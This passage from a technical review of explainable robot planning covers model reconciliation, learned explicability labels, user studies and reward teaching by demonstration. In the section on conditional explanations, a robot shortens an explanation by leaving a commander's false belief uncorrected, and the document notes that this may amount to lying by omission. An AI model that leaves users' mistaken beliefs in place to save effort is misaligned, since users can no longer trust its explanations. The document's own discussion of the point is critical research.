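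The robot has to rule out both options, whichever of the 16 models the commander has:

| What the robot has told the commander | Candidate models in which its route is the best |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 16 |
| The passage from P1 to P9 is closed | 10 of 16 |
| Also that it cannot use its hands | 12 of 16 |
| Also that clearing rubble requires hands | 16 of 16 |

The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the candidates in which it works. If all 16 are equally likely, saying nothing has a robustness of 0.31. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1, so here it needs all three messages, the same three that Sreedharan and colleagues give in their example.

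The robot does not have to check all 16 candidates to know that an explanation works. It needs only two:

- The most permissive model makes every plan as easy as possible. Here, both passages are open, the robot can use its hands, and clearing rubble does not require them.
- The least permissive model makes every plan as hard as possible. Here, both passages are closed, the robot cannot use its hands, and clearing rubble requires them.

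The robot applies the explanation to both models, then checks that its plan is the best one in the most permissive model and at least works in the least permissive one. Any plan that works in one candidate also works in the most permissive model at the same cost. So if no plan is better than the robot's in that model, none is better in any other candidate. Both models are themselves candidates, so an explanation that fails either check would fail for a possible user.

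With 16 candidates, this method took 292 seconds on average, compared with 936 seconds for a separate search on each candidate. With only two candidates, it saved no time. Separate searches can also produce 16 different explanations, with no indication of which one to give.

The same method can produce one explanation for a whole team. Facts in every member's model count as known, and facts in only some of the models count as possible.

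### Asking a question first

A conformant explanation may include things the user already knows. In the example, the commander knows that clearing rubble requires hands, so the third message is unnecessary. A conditional explanation avoids some of this by including questions whose answers determine the next message.

For instance, the robot could tell the commander that the passage from P1 to P9 is closed, then ask whether she thinks the passage from P4 to P5 is open. If she says no, she has already ruled out the second option, and the robot can stop after one message and one question. If she says yes, the robot also has to send the other two messages, so the exchange has four parts, one more than the conformant explanation.

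To decide whether a question is worthwhile, Sreedharan and colleagues calculate

cost of asking = 1 + cost after the better answer + γ × cost after the worse answer

The number γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much weight the worse answer gets. After the first message in the example, the better answer leaves nothing to explain and the worse answer leaves two messages, so asking costs 1 + 2γ. Sending both messages without asking costs 2. With γ = 0.4, the value the researchers used in their tests, asking costs 1.8 and is the better choice. With γ = 1, asking costs 3, so sending both messages is better.

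The commander in the example wrongly thinks that the passage from P4 to P5 is closed. The robot can stop early only because of this mistake, which it leaves uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as lying by omission.

Their tests also suggest that questions save less effort than one might expect. They compared conformant and conditional explanations on 30 planning problems with simulated users. Asking questions reduced the number of updates in 17 problems and never increased it. But when questions were counted along with updates, the conditional exchange was longer in 19 problems and shorter in four. Asking questions may still be worthwhile if answering one is much easier than absorbing a new fact, which these tests could not measure.

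### Assuming that the user has a simpler model

Sometimes a system has no useful estimate of the user's model. If it can collect judgements from similar users, it can train a labelling model, as Sreedharan and colleagues do. Otherwise, it can assume that the user's model is a simplified version of its own, with some facts missing but none wrong.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, use this assumption to answer questions of the form "Why this and not that?" In one example, a Mars rover plans to recharge at its lander before it collects a rock sample. The operator asks why it does not go straight to the rock. The rover finds an answer in three steps:

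1. It lists the facts that the operator might not know. Here there are four, three about battery levels and one about storage. Removing different combinations of them gives 16 simplified versions of the rover's model.
2. It keeps the versions in which the operator's suggestion would work, since the operator presumably thinks that it would.
3. It takes the simplest of the remaining versions and looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the suggestion fail in them.

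The rover answers that sampling requires a battery level above 75%. It does not need to know which version of the model the operator has in mind. Each added fact can only restrict what is possible, so an explanation that rules out the suggestion in the simplest versions also rules it out in more detailed ones. The rover also does not need to show that its own plan works, because removing a requirement cannot make a working plan fail.

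If the user suggests several alternatives, finding the smallest set of facts becomes much harder. A faster method repeatedly picks the fact that rules out the most remaining alternatives per change to the user's model. In tests on five kinds of planning problem, ruling out four alternatives took about two facts on average. In the rover problems, the faster method took 49 seconds, compared with 204 seconds for an exact search, and its explanations required only 5% more changes.

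The user's question can also show how much detail to give. In one demonstration, a real robot putting away groceries needed a person's help to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. If a layperson asks why, the robot can explain that it cannot reach the shelf. An expert might suggest gripping the jar lower, and the robot can then explain that its gripper would hit the table.

This method is less reliable when the user has false beliefs. Suppose the operator wrongly thinks the lander's charger is broken. The fact about the 75% battery level still shows that going straight to the rock would fail. But the operator will now think the rover's own plan fails too, and the explanation doesn't correct this. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting users ask about any step they think is impossible. The user then has to find the disagreement, but is often in a better position to do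 so.

### User studies

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the basic method in two studies based on the damaged building. In the first, 22 people played the robot. They saw the robot's map and route next to a teammate's map, which could differ from the robot's, and marked the changes they would tell the teammate about. Each person did this for 12 routes.

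Twelve of the participants could say as much as they liked, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore produce such explanations but do not seem to prefer them when communication is unrestricted. In both groups, more people agreed that map changes were necessary for an explanation than that they were sufficient. Some added other arguments, such as comparisons of the costs of two routes. Because everyone was instructed to mark changes on the map, the study is weak evidence that people would choose this kind of explanation unprompted.

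In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They had to say whether each of the robot's routes was the best one or merely possible. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and paid 5 for an explanation. The robot gave one of three kinds of explanation at random:

- every difference between the maps;
- a minimally complete explanation;
- a partial explanation, which showed that the route was possible but did not always show that it was the best.

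People who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer, even when a partial explanation left open whether a better route existed.

People were less predictable about when they wanted an explanation. They asked for one in about a third of the cases where the route was the best on their own map, and did not ask in about 40% of the cases where their map showed a better route. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and the failures to ask mainly to people's limited ability to work out the best route. This limitation is a problem for the theory, which assumes that users notice whenever their model contains a better plan.

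The study suggests that people can understand explanations of this kind, but no comparison group judged the same routes without access to explanations. The researchers also knew each participant's model, because they had supplied the map. They did not test conformant or conditional explanations, so the studies do not show how well people cope with unnecessary messages or extra questions.

### Explaining through dialogue

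Another approach lets the user find the disagreement by asking questions. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts without any model of the user. The user asks about a decision, and the system replies with a set of facts that imply it. The user can then object or ask about something else, and the system responds with further arguments. The dialogue ends when the user has no more questions or objections. The goal is for the user to understand why the system made the decision, whether or not they agree with it.

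Vasileiou and colleagues tested this with 97 people who had to find out why a home robot had lost its internet connection. One group got a single explanation based on what the researchers had told participants in the introduction. The other group could choose from four follow-up questions and stop at any time.

| Group | People | Understanding (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
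| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference between the two main groups is very large, but it probably overstates the benefit of dialogue. The test of understanding had four multiple-choice questions, and someone guessing at random would normally score more than 0.30. The single explanation may have misled people or left out facts needed to answer the questions. The dialogue group could also get more information, and a longer single explanation might have removed much of the difference. People chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may have been more motivated to begin with.

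### When the system's model may be wrong

All the methods described so far keep the system's model fixed and change only the user's. This is a poor fit for a home robot, because its owner often knows more than it does about what is in the kitchen.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a method that can update either the robot's model or the person's. It starts when the person interrupts the robot or does something the robot did not predict. In the second case, the robot describes what it expected and asks the person to explain. A language model then infers from the person's words whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. If the robot is missing it, the robot adds the fact to its model and describes the change. If the person is missing it, the robot tells them the fact and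 asks them to repeat it in their own words.

Moorman and colleagues plan to test this with people and a robot preparing a dinner party, where each side starts with correct but incomplete information. They would measure how many facts differ between the two models after each exchange. They report no results, and the planned test does not cover cases where one side starts with a false belief.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a similar system for a wheelchair with a robot arm, designed for people with severe motor impairments. The user asks why the robot cannot do something, such as pick up "the greenish cup". A language model matches the user's words to the robot's records and looks for the disagreement in four steps:

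1. Check whether the robot knows this type of object.
2. Check whether the action is in fact possible already.
3. Check whether the robot has located the object in the room.
4. Check whether the action has an unmet requirement, such as having to grasp a bottle before pouring from it. If there is none, the robot explains that it has not learned the action.

The robot reports the first problem it finds, and the user can then correct the robot. For example, if the robot says it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the robot has not located an object, the same language model, which can process images, searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. Users cannot teach the robot new types of object or new actions in this way.

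The researchers tested the explanations and suggestions on 40 recorded situations, running each one three times:

| Task | Situations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether the robot has located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain an unmet requirement | 11 | 78.8% |
| Explain an unmet requirement, with a glossary | 11 | 92.4% |
| Suggest how to find an object | 16 | 78.1% |

The glossary translated unusual names in the robot's records. For example, the robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on every task, so the explanations did not rely on common sense alone.

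One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. But the same language model had produced the answers, so it may have shared some of their errors. No user study has yet tested whether the explanations help the people the system is meant for. When a user corrects the state of an object such as a drawer or a microwave, the robot overwrites its record without checking. This is convenient when the user is right, but a mistaken user would replace a correct record with a false one.

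## Learning only how explanations change a user's judgement

Model reconciliation needs an estimate of the user's model of the system, or at least an assumption about what that model leaves out. A labelling model needs neither, because it only predicts whether a user will find a step of the system's behaviour explicable after hearing a given set of messages.

### Why the user's model of the system is hard to learn

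People's behaviour seldom reveals their model of a robot. Watching an employee carry boxes helps in learning that model only if, as Sreedharan and colleagues note in their textbook, the employee assumes that the robot's task model is the same as their own.

A learned model may also use concepts the user does not have. The warehouse robot plans with a slip probability for every cell, so a system could try to fit such probabilities to the employee's answers. But the employee may have only a vague idea that parts of the floor are bad. The fitted model might then predict their answers well but not their reaction to a message about slipping. Sreedharan and colleagues raise this problem in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*.

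How people move around a robot reveals something about what they expect of it. Someone walking past a robot arm that is packing a box will pass close by if they think the arm will stay over the box, and keep their distance if they think it might swing out. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) tried to infer such expectations from people's movements. A second-order mental model is a robot's estimate of a person's model of the robot.

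Brooks and Szafir had participants move a character across a grid while avoiding a virtual robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. The researchers told each participant which robot to expect and checked that the participant had understood, so they knew which expectation the method should infer. The method works like Bayesian IRL, except that the person's goal is known and the four expectations take the place of the reward functions.

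Of the 102 people recruited, 10 provided data for setting the rewards and 92 provided data for the test. The method ranked the correct expectation first in 45.2% of cases (25% by chance) and in the top two in 78.5% (50% by chance). Taking these expectations into account did not clearly improve predictions of where people were going.

Most of the errors were confusions between the stationary robot and the one heading for a fixed goal, or between the random robot and the chasing one. A person can safely pass close to a robot that stands still or follows a fixed route, but not to one that moves at random or gives chase. So people's movements seem to reveal mainly how safe they think it is to pass close to it. A robot could use this to decide how much room to leave, but an explanation has to correct a more specific belief. The method is also little help with an employee who watches the robot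 from across the room.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

Sreedharan and colleagues ask people for something easier than a demonstration. An employee may not know what the robot should do, but can still point out which of its steps are surprising. The procedure has five parts:

1. Write messages about the robot's model, each of which corresponds to one or more parameters of its MDP. "The robot slips with probability 0.25 on grey cells" gives part of the transition function for every grey cell. A message about the cost of each move gives part of the reward function.
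2. Show people examples of the robot's behaviour after they have heard a random subset of the messages.
3. Ask whether each step was explicable. One training example might record that the robot moved right from cell (1, 2) to cell (2, 2), that the person had heard the message about slipping, and that they found the step explicable.
4. Train a labelling model to predict these answers.
5. When the robot has to explain a new run, use the labelling model to choose the messages.

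If E is the set of messages, the function to learn is

L(s, a, s′; E) = 1 if the step could occur under a policy that is optimal in M_user + E, and 0 otherwise.

As before, M_user + E is the user's model of the system after the messages have updated it. The robot never has to work out M_user, because it learns an approximation of L, written L̂, directly from people's answers. It then chooses the set of messages that minimises

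cost(E) + α Σ [1 − L̂(s, a, s′; E)], with the sum running over the steps of the run.

The first term penalizes communication, and the second adds a penalty of α for each step the user would still find odd.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a full battery and picks up a fragile box. It then takes three steps towards the station, where it has to have the box inspected, and all three look odd to the employee. Each message costs 1, and the penalty is 2 for each odd step:

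| Messages | Cost of messages | Odd steps left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| "This box is fragile" | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| "Fragile boxes need inspection at the station" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best explanation gives only the inspection rule, because the employee can infer from the robot's behaviour that the box is fragile. A minimally complete explanation would also state that the box is fragile, because the formal definition does not account for this inference. A labelling model can learn that people make this inference without representing how they make it.

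The answer depends on the penalty. If α were 0.3, the penalty for saying nothing would be 0.9 and the robot would stay silent. In the textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues give a stricter version, which looks for the smallest set of messages that leaves no odd steps. The two versions can give different results. If a fourth step also looked odd and took three more messages to explain, the stricter version would send all three, but the original would leave the step unexplained because the penalty for doing so is only 2.

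A simpler system would let the employee point to a step that seems odd, then give facts about that step. This can miss the source of the confusion. For example, an employee who has mixed up the box codes may expect an inspection and find it odd when the robot goes straight to the chute. Facts about the chute would not help. The labelling model can learn that a message about the codes changes how the employee judges the trip to the chute, because it learns from the effect of each message, whatever the message is about.

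Seven messages give only 128 possible sets, so the robot can check them all. A much longer list would need a faster search. The method also explains only behaviour that the user has seen. Explaining a whole policy would mean justifying what the robot would do in every situation, including rare ones such as slipping several times in a row.

### The simulations

Sreedharan and colleagues first tested the method on three small tasks. They created each simulated user by changing three randomly chosen parameters of the robot's model, such as the position of the box or the probability of slipping. Each message reset the matching parameter in the user's model to the robot's value. The simulated user labelled a step as odd if the action was not optimal or the result was impossible under its current model.

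| Task | Grid | Simulated users | Training examples for each | Test examples for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 6 × 6 | 20 | about 220 | about 28 |
| Four Rooms | 9 × 9 | 20 | 900 | 100 |
| Warehouse | 9 × 9 | 20 | 900 | 100 |

The labelling model was a decision tree, which sorts examples with a series of tests such as "has the user heard the message about slipping?" Sreedharan and colleagues measured how its average accuracy changed with the amount of training data, and concluded that even this simple model could easily learn the effect of the messages.

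This shows that the function can be learned when users follow the definition exactly. The simulated users never forgot a message, misunderstood one or drew their own conclusions from it. Each tree was also trained and tested on the same simulated user, so the simulations did not test whether a labelling model works for someone new.

### The user study

The user study tested whether real people with similar background knowledge respond consistently enough for the method to work. Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told participants that the robot could not pass through racks, had to go to the station when its battery was low, and should take the shortest route to its goal. Participants also learned which symbol meant a full battery and took a short test on all of this.

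Participants then watched eight runs in which the robot had a full battery and a fragile box, and labelled its steps. They saw the first run without any explanation, and received one new message before each of the other seven. The messages came in random order, and everyone had received all seven by the last run.

Sreedharan and colleagues excluded seven people who had found nothing odd in the first run and trained a decision tree on the answers of the other 38. They evaluated it with tenfold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The average score was 0.935.

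A high score was easy to reach because most of the steps were not odd. In one random test set, only about 7% of the labels were "inexplicable", so a model that always answered "explicable" would have been right about 93% of the time. Sreedharan and colleagues do not report this comparison. If other parts of the data had a similar share of odd steps, the decision tree was hardly more accurate than a model that ignores the messages.

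Their other figures suggest that the model did learn something, though it missed nearly half of the steps that needed explaining. On the same test set, precision was 0.9637 and recall was 0.9568. The researchers do not say which answer these scores refer to, but "explicable" seems more likely, because the other reading would imply an accuracy above 99%. If the scores do refer to "explicable", then out of 100 steps of which seven were odd, the model would have caught about four of the seven and wrongly flagged about four others. Flagging eight steps at random would usually catch one odd step or none.

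Removing the seven people makes the result harder to interpret. They may not have been paying attention, or they may have trusted the robot to have a reason for its detour. A robot would meet both kinds of user in practice. Keeping them could have raised the score, since "explicable" is the easy answer to predict, or lowered it, since they disagreed with everyone else about the station. The study was meant to find out whether people's answers vary too much, and removing these people took out some of the variation.

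The test sets were also random samples of answers, so the same person's answers could appear in both the training and test data. Holding out whole participants would have been a better test of how well the model works for a new user.

The most encouraging result is that the model predicted people would find the trip to the station odd without an explanation, and that the inspection rule alone would be enough to explain it. The model also predicted that nobody would need an explanation for slipping. The prediction about slipping may not hold elsewhere, because a slip in the study only tilted the picture of the robot and did not delay it. Sreedharan and colleagues did not give the chosen messages to new users, so the study does not show whether they work better than other messages.

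### Different users, message order and memory

The method assumes that the people who provide the labels have models similar to that of the person who will hear the explanation. How alike people are depends on the question. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in everyday situations, such as when its owner is upset but busy working. On average, the most popular action in a situation was the first choice of only 51.5% of respondents. When each participant saw one situation a second time, 56 changed their first choice and 43 kept it.

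These were choices among many actions, which leave more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no judgement. Some of the inconsistency may also come from inattention. But the inconsistency suggests that even a single person's answers would be quite noisy training data for a labelling model.

Sreedharan and colleagues propose sorting users into types and training a labelling model for each. The robot would then work out a new user's type from their first few answers. They suggest treating this as a partially observable MDP, in which the type is hidden and the answers are clues to it.

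The seven people who found nothing odd could be one such type. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 7/45, or 0.16, that a new user belongs to this type. People of this type accept the trip to the station with probability 0.95, and everyone else accepts it with probability 0.1. If the user accepts the trip, the probability that they belong to this type rises to 0.64, and the robot has good reason to say less. Sreedharan and colleagues did not test this proposal. It would need enough labels to train a model for each type, and the types would have to be stable from one task to another.

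Another assumption is that the order of the messages does not matter. Sreedharan and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy, because the messages are mostly separate facts about the robot. The user study randomised the order, which spreads any effect of order across the data but does not rule one out. People might remember the latest message best, or an earlier message might change how they interpret it.

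The basic model also assumes that people judge each step from the current state alone. If an employee sees the robot go to the station, leave, and return, the second trip may look odd because the employee remembers the first. But the labelling model has to give both trips the same label if the state does not record earlier visits.

To allow for memory, Sreedharan and colleagues tried a conditional random field, a model that labels a whole sequence at once so that each label can depend on its neighbours. The model reached 80% accuracy in a version of the warehouse where simulated users expected the robot to visit two places. This is lower than the score in the user study, but the two are not directly comparable because the share of odd steps may have differed.

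The method also does not fully avoid the problem of shared concepts, because it assumes that the robot describes the task in at least as much detail as the user does and that they share some vocabulary. If people judge the robot by something that its state leaves out, such as how close it comes to them, the labelling model cannot learn this. If none of the prewritten messages addresses the user's confusion, choosing among them will not help.

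### Changing the behaviour instead of explaining it

The labelling model grew out of earlier work on choosing behaviour that needs no explanation. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) assume that people understand a plan by linking each action to a task. In one example, a rover has to collect and store a resource and observe two places. A person labels each of its actions "collect", "store" or "observe", or leaves it unlabelled if it makes no sense. When the rover sets off towards a place it has to observe and then turns back, the step back gets no label. The plan's explicability is the share of actions with at least one label.

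Zhang and colleagues train a conditional random field to predict these labels, and the robot uses the predictions to choose a plan that is explicable and takes little effort. They tested this with a robot arm building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to move, but looked the same as the others. The plan that took the least effort was often to leave a heavy block where it was and build on top of it, even if this took more moves and looked wasteful.

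Thirteen people labelled videos of both kinds of plan for eight towers:

| Plan | Actions with a task label | Average rating for comprehensibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 77.8% | 6.92 |
| Chosen with the learned labels | 97.3% | 9.65 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers chose towers for which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the average benefit over all towers would be smaller.

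Sreedharan and colleagues' later method differs from Zhang and colleagues' mainly by adding messages to the inputs, replacing the task labels with a yes or no, and judging one step at a time. Its data is also easier to collect, because it only needs examples of what the robot already does, with different sets of messages. Zhang and colleagues' method needs a balanced set of explicable and inexplicable plans, and there is no obvious way to sample these from all possible plans.

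If a system has an estimate of the user's model but does not know how people compare plans, it can learn just the comparison. In the textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues calculate how far the robot's plan is from the nearest expected plan in its actions, its states and the links between its actions, and fit these distances to people's ratings. The distance in actions is 1 minus the fraction of actions in either plan that appear in both. If the user expects Fetch to pick up a block, move and put it down, and Fetch also tucks in its arm, the plans share three of four actions, so the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

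An explicable plan is useful when there is no time to talk, but explaining can have a lower cost. In the tower study, telling people "the block on the left is heavy" might have made the lowest-cost plan look sensible. A robot can compare the two options by adding up the costs of the plan and the messages and the penalty for odd steps. If moving the heavy block costs 3 more than leaving it and the message costs 1, the robot should leave the block and explain.

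### Language models in place of human labellers

Collecting labels from people takes time, and each new task needs new labels. A language model might be able to provide them instead, but it would have to predict what a person would think of the robot, which is harder than judging the robot's behaviour.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on this problem in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 20 short descriptions of robot behaviour and asked the models whether an observer would find each behaviour explicable, predictable, revealing about the robot's goal, or deliberately ambiguous. GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 people.

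But GPT-4 did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details. When they added that the observer could not see the robot, the right answer was "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. By contrast, of 20 people who watched a video of a real robot, 75% chose "can't say" when the researchers blurred the robot.

GPT-4 also switched between yes and no when Verma and colleagues repeated a question ten times. The results they highlight come from the most random setting, so some switching is unsurprising. The failure with the unseen robot is more serious for labelling, because the model has to keep track of what the user does and does not know.

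Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) got more favourable results in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* The average rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's was 0.82 for how a robot should communicate after problems such as an error, and 0.83 for how desirable, intentional and surprising a behaviour was. No model did well at predicting when people judge a robot differently from a human who does the same thing. Asking the models to reason step by step made their answers less like people's.

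The models also tended to give higher ratings than people. Rank correlation is unaffected by this because it compares only the order of the ratings. But a labelling model has to give a yes or no for each step, so one that rates steps too highly would miss many of those that people find odd.

Newer models still have some of these problems. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on adapted versions of five studies of explanations:

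| What the study measured | What it compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in watching a recommended film | 6 explanation types | 0.76 |
| Learning from an AI system | 3 explanation types | 0.71 |
| Accuracy when working with AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Success at improving an AI system | 3 explanation types | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection | 200 plans | 0.51 |

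The last figure measures how much the models, like people, preferred plans that required smaller changes. The overall average was 0.65, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.88. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61, so a newer or larger model was not necessarily a better stand-in. The averages are less impressive than they look for the studies with only three options, because half of all possible orders of three items have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one.

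Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can rank explanations correctly even if its ratings are wrong. Suppose people rate one explanation 5 and another 4. A model that rates them 6 and 5.4 rates both too high but still ranks them correctly. A model that rates them 5.2 and 5.4 reverses the order. The model's ranking is therefore more reliable when people's ratings are further apart. The researchers recommend using language models alongside user studies, not in place of them.

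Using models as stand-ins for people can also hide how much people disagree. Xu and colleagues gave their companion-robot questions to seven recent models, each with 16 different personalities. In samples of equal size, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per situation, while the models' averages ranged from 2.06 to 3.46. The most common answer across GPT-5.6-sol's personalities matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time and was an action the person had explicitly rejected 11.7% of the time.

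Always giving the most popular human answer to each question would match only 49.1% of individual choices, so the model, at 41.0%, was fairly good at predicting the typical answer. But a robot would also need to predict which users would answer differently, particularly if it has to sort users into types.

Other work supports this. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models give overly positive answers, are sensitive to wording and struggle to predict individuals. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which includes a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of AI agents.

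A language model could still reduce the work by screening a long list of messages, so that people only have to label behaviour after the most promising ones. To replace the labellers entirely, it would have to predict how one message changes a person's judgement of one step, which none of these studies measured. An easy first test would be to give a language model the runs and messages from the warehouse study and check how many of the steps that participants found odd it also identifies.

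## Explaining the system's goals by tracking what the user has inferred

A labelling model predicts whether a user will find a particular step odd, but people also need to know what a system will do in situations they have not seen. For example, a self-driving car may brake suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car gives safety far more weight than speed will expect this, but others may be frightened. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) argues that passengers can predict such behaviour if they have a good sense of the car's reward function.

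A user can infer a system's reward function by watching it act, much as a system can infer what a user wants. The system keeps a model of what the user has inferred so far and can use it to choose what to show or tell the user next.

### Teaching by demonstration

Huang and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. List the reward functions the user might consider, with a starting probability for each.
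2. For every situation the system could demonstrate, work out its best behaviour and predict how seeing it would change the user's probabilities.
3. Show the demonstration that would give the true reward function the highest probability.
4. Update the model of the user and repeat, stopping after ten demonstrations or when another would not help.

The second step works like Bayesian IRL, with the user as the learner. Each reward function is a set of weights on features such as speed or distance from other cars.

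Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery robot that can cross mud or go around it. To this robot, crossing the mud is as bad as taking three extra steps. Suppose the user thinks it could be as bad as 1, 3, 5 or 7 steps and considers all four equally likely:

| Demonstration | Costs the user still considers possible | Probability of the true cost |
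|---|---|---|
| There is no mud on the way | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0.25 |
| The robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud | 3, 5, 7 | 0.33 |
| The robot crosses mud to save four steps | 1, 3 | 0.50 |
| Both of the last two | 3 | 1.00 |

The robot should start by crossing the mud, then show the two-step detour.

This calculation assumes exact inference, in which the user rules out every reward function under which another path would be better than the robot's. But people may not notice the difference between the best path and a slightly worse one. Huang and colleagues therefore also model users who keep any reward function whose best path is close enough to the demonstrated one, and users who multiply each reward function's probability by exp(−λd), where d is the distance between its best path and the demonstrated one. They measure distance by lost reward, by physical separation, or by whether the paths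 follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car.

If d is the lost reward and λ = 1, the two mud demonstrations raise the probability of the true cost only to 0.56. A robot that assumed exact inference would stop teaching too early.

### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated car in 21,216 highway situations, each with one other car. Many of these reveal little, because a car with an empty road ahead drives the same way whether it is cautious or aggressive. The exact-inference model chose just one example. In that situation, every other reward function on its list would have led to a slightly different path, so the example ruled them all out.

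Participants watched the examples and then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted for them if they were right and against them if they were wrong. The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check.

The best approximate model did significantly better than exact inference (p = 0.025). It assumed that people keep any reward function whose best path looks similar to the one they saw. But Huang and colleagues used the same scores to pick it as the best of five approximate models, so the result is less reliable than the p-value suggests. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference, even though they showed more examples.

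A follow-up tested whether choosing examples was worthwhile by showing another 28 people the car in eight random situations. Examples chosen using the best approximate model did not work significantly better, because people generalised too much from what they had seen. Those who saw the car merge ahead of others, but never behind, tended to think that it always merged ahead. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen neither kind of merge.

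The researchers therefore added a rule that the examples must include every strategy:

| Examples | p-value for the comparison with random examples |
|---|---|
| Chosen with the best approximate model | 0.23 |
| Random, but including every strategy | 0.159 |
| Chosen with the model and including every strategy | 0.049 |

The last result would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence for the full method. Still, the pattern of mistakes suggests that users did not reason only about rewards, because someone who did would not conclude from one merge that the car always merges ahead.

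### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

Standard IRL measures how informative a demonstration is by comparing it with paths that differ by one action and are optimal afterwards. Lee and colleagues point out that users are unlikely to think of these paths. Someone who has seen the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud may expect it to take four extra steps next time. If the robot crosses the mud instead, the demonstration is informative because it contradicts that expectation.

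Their method samples reward functions from its model of the user's current beliefs and works out which path the user would expect under each. It then picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining reward functions. After each demonstration, it updates its model of the user's beliefs and takes a new sample, whereas Huang and colleagues use the same list of reward functions throughout. The method can also introduce features gradually, for example by teaching about mud before charging stations.

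Lee and colleagues tested this with 216 people in three simple games. Participants knew which features mattered but had to infer how much, then predict the robot's best path in new situations:

| Difficulty of the test | Correct after demonstrations chosen with one-action comparisons | Correct after demonstrations chosen with the user's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% |
| Hard | 37% | 44% |

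Both differences were significant, but the overall difference was not. Participants felt the second kind of demonstration took more effort. The loss on easy tests came from the version that did not introduce features gradually, where participants got 75% right, compared with 91% in the gradual version. Surprising demonstrations may therefore work better when people have less to learn at once, although gradual introduction had no significant effect on its own.

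The model of the user was better at predicting which tests people would find difficult. It rated a test as hard if few of the reward functions the user might still believe is correct would produce the right path. Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. A system could use these ratings to warn people about situations where they are most likely to misjudge it.

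Both methods choose one demonstration at a time, which can miss a sequence that works better as a whole. In *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a volume of workshop papers, Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein treat the whole sequence as a planning problem. Their "explainer MDP" has the same states, actions and transition function as the original task, but its reward depends on what the user believes:

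R_explain(s, a, belief) = P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, R) over reward functions R sampled from the user's belief

Suppose an action has a probability of 0.9 under the true reward function. Demonstrating it scores 3 if the user expects it with probability 0.3, but only 1 if the user already expects it with probability 0.9. Maximising the total score over several steps favours behaviour that is typical of the system but surprising to the user.

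As written, the formula could also favour atypical behaviour. For example, an action the system would take with probability 0.1 scores 10 if the user assigns it a probability of 0.01. Choudhury and colleagues report that their method does better than baseline methods in simulation, but they have not yet compared it with other teaching algorithms or tested it on people.

### Correcting a user's goals in words

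If a system can work out what the user has missed, it may be quicker to tell them. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes proposed this in 2019 as reward coaching. The system watches someone do a task, infers which parts of the reward function are missing from that person's own model of the task, and tells them about those parts.

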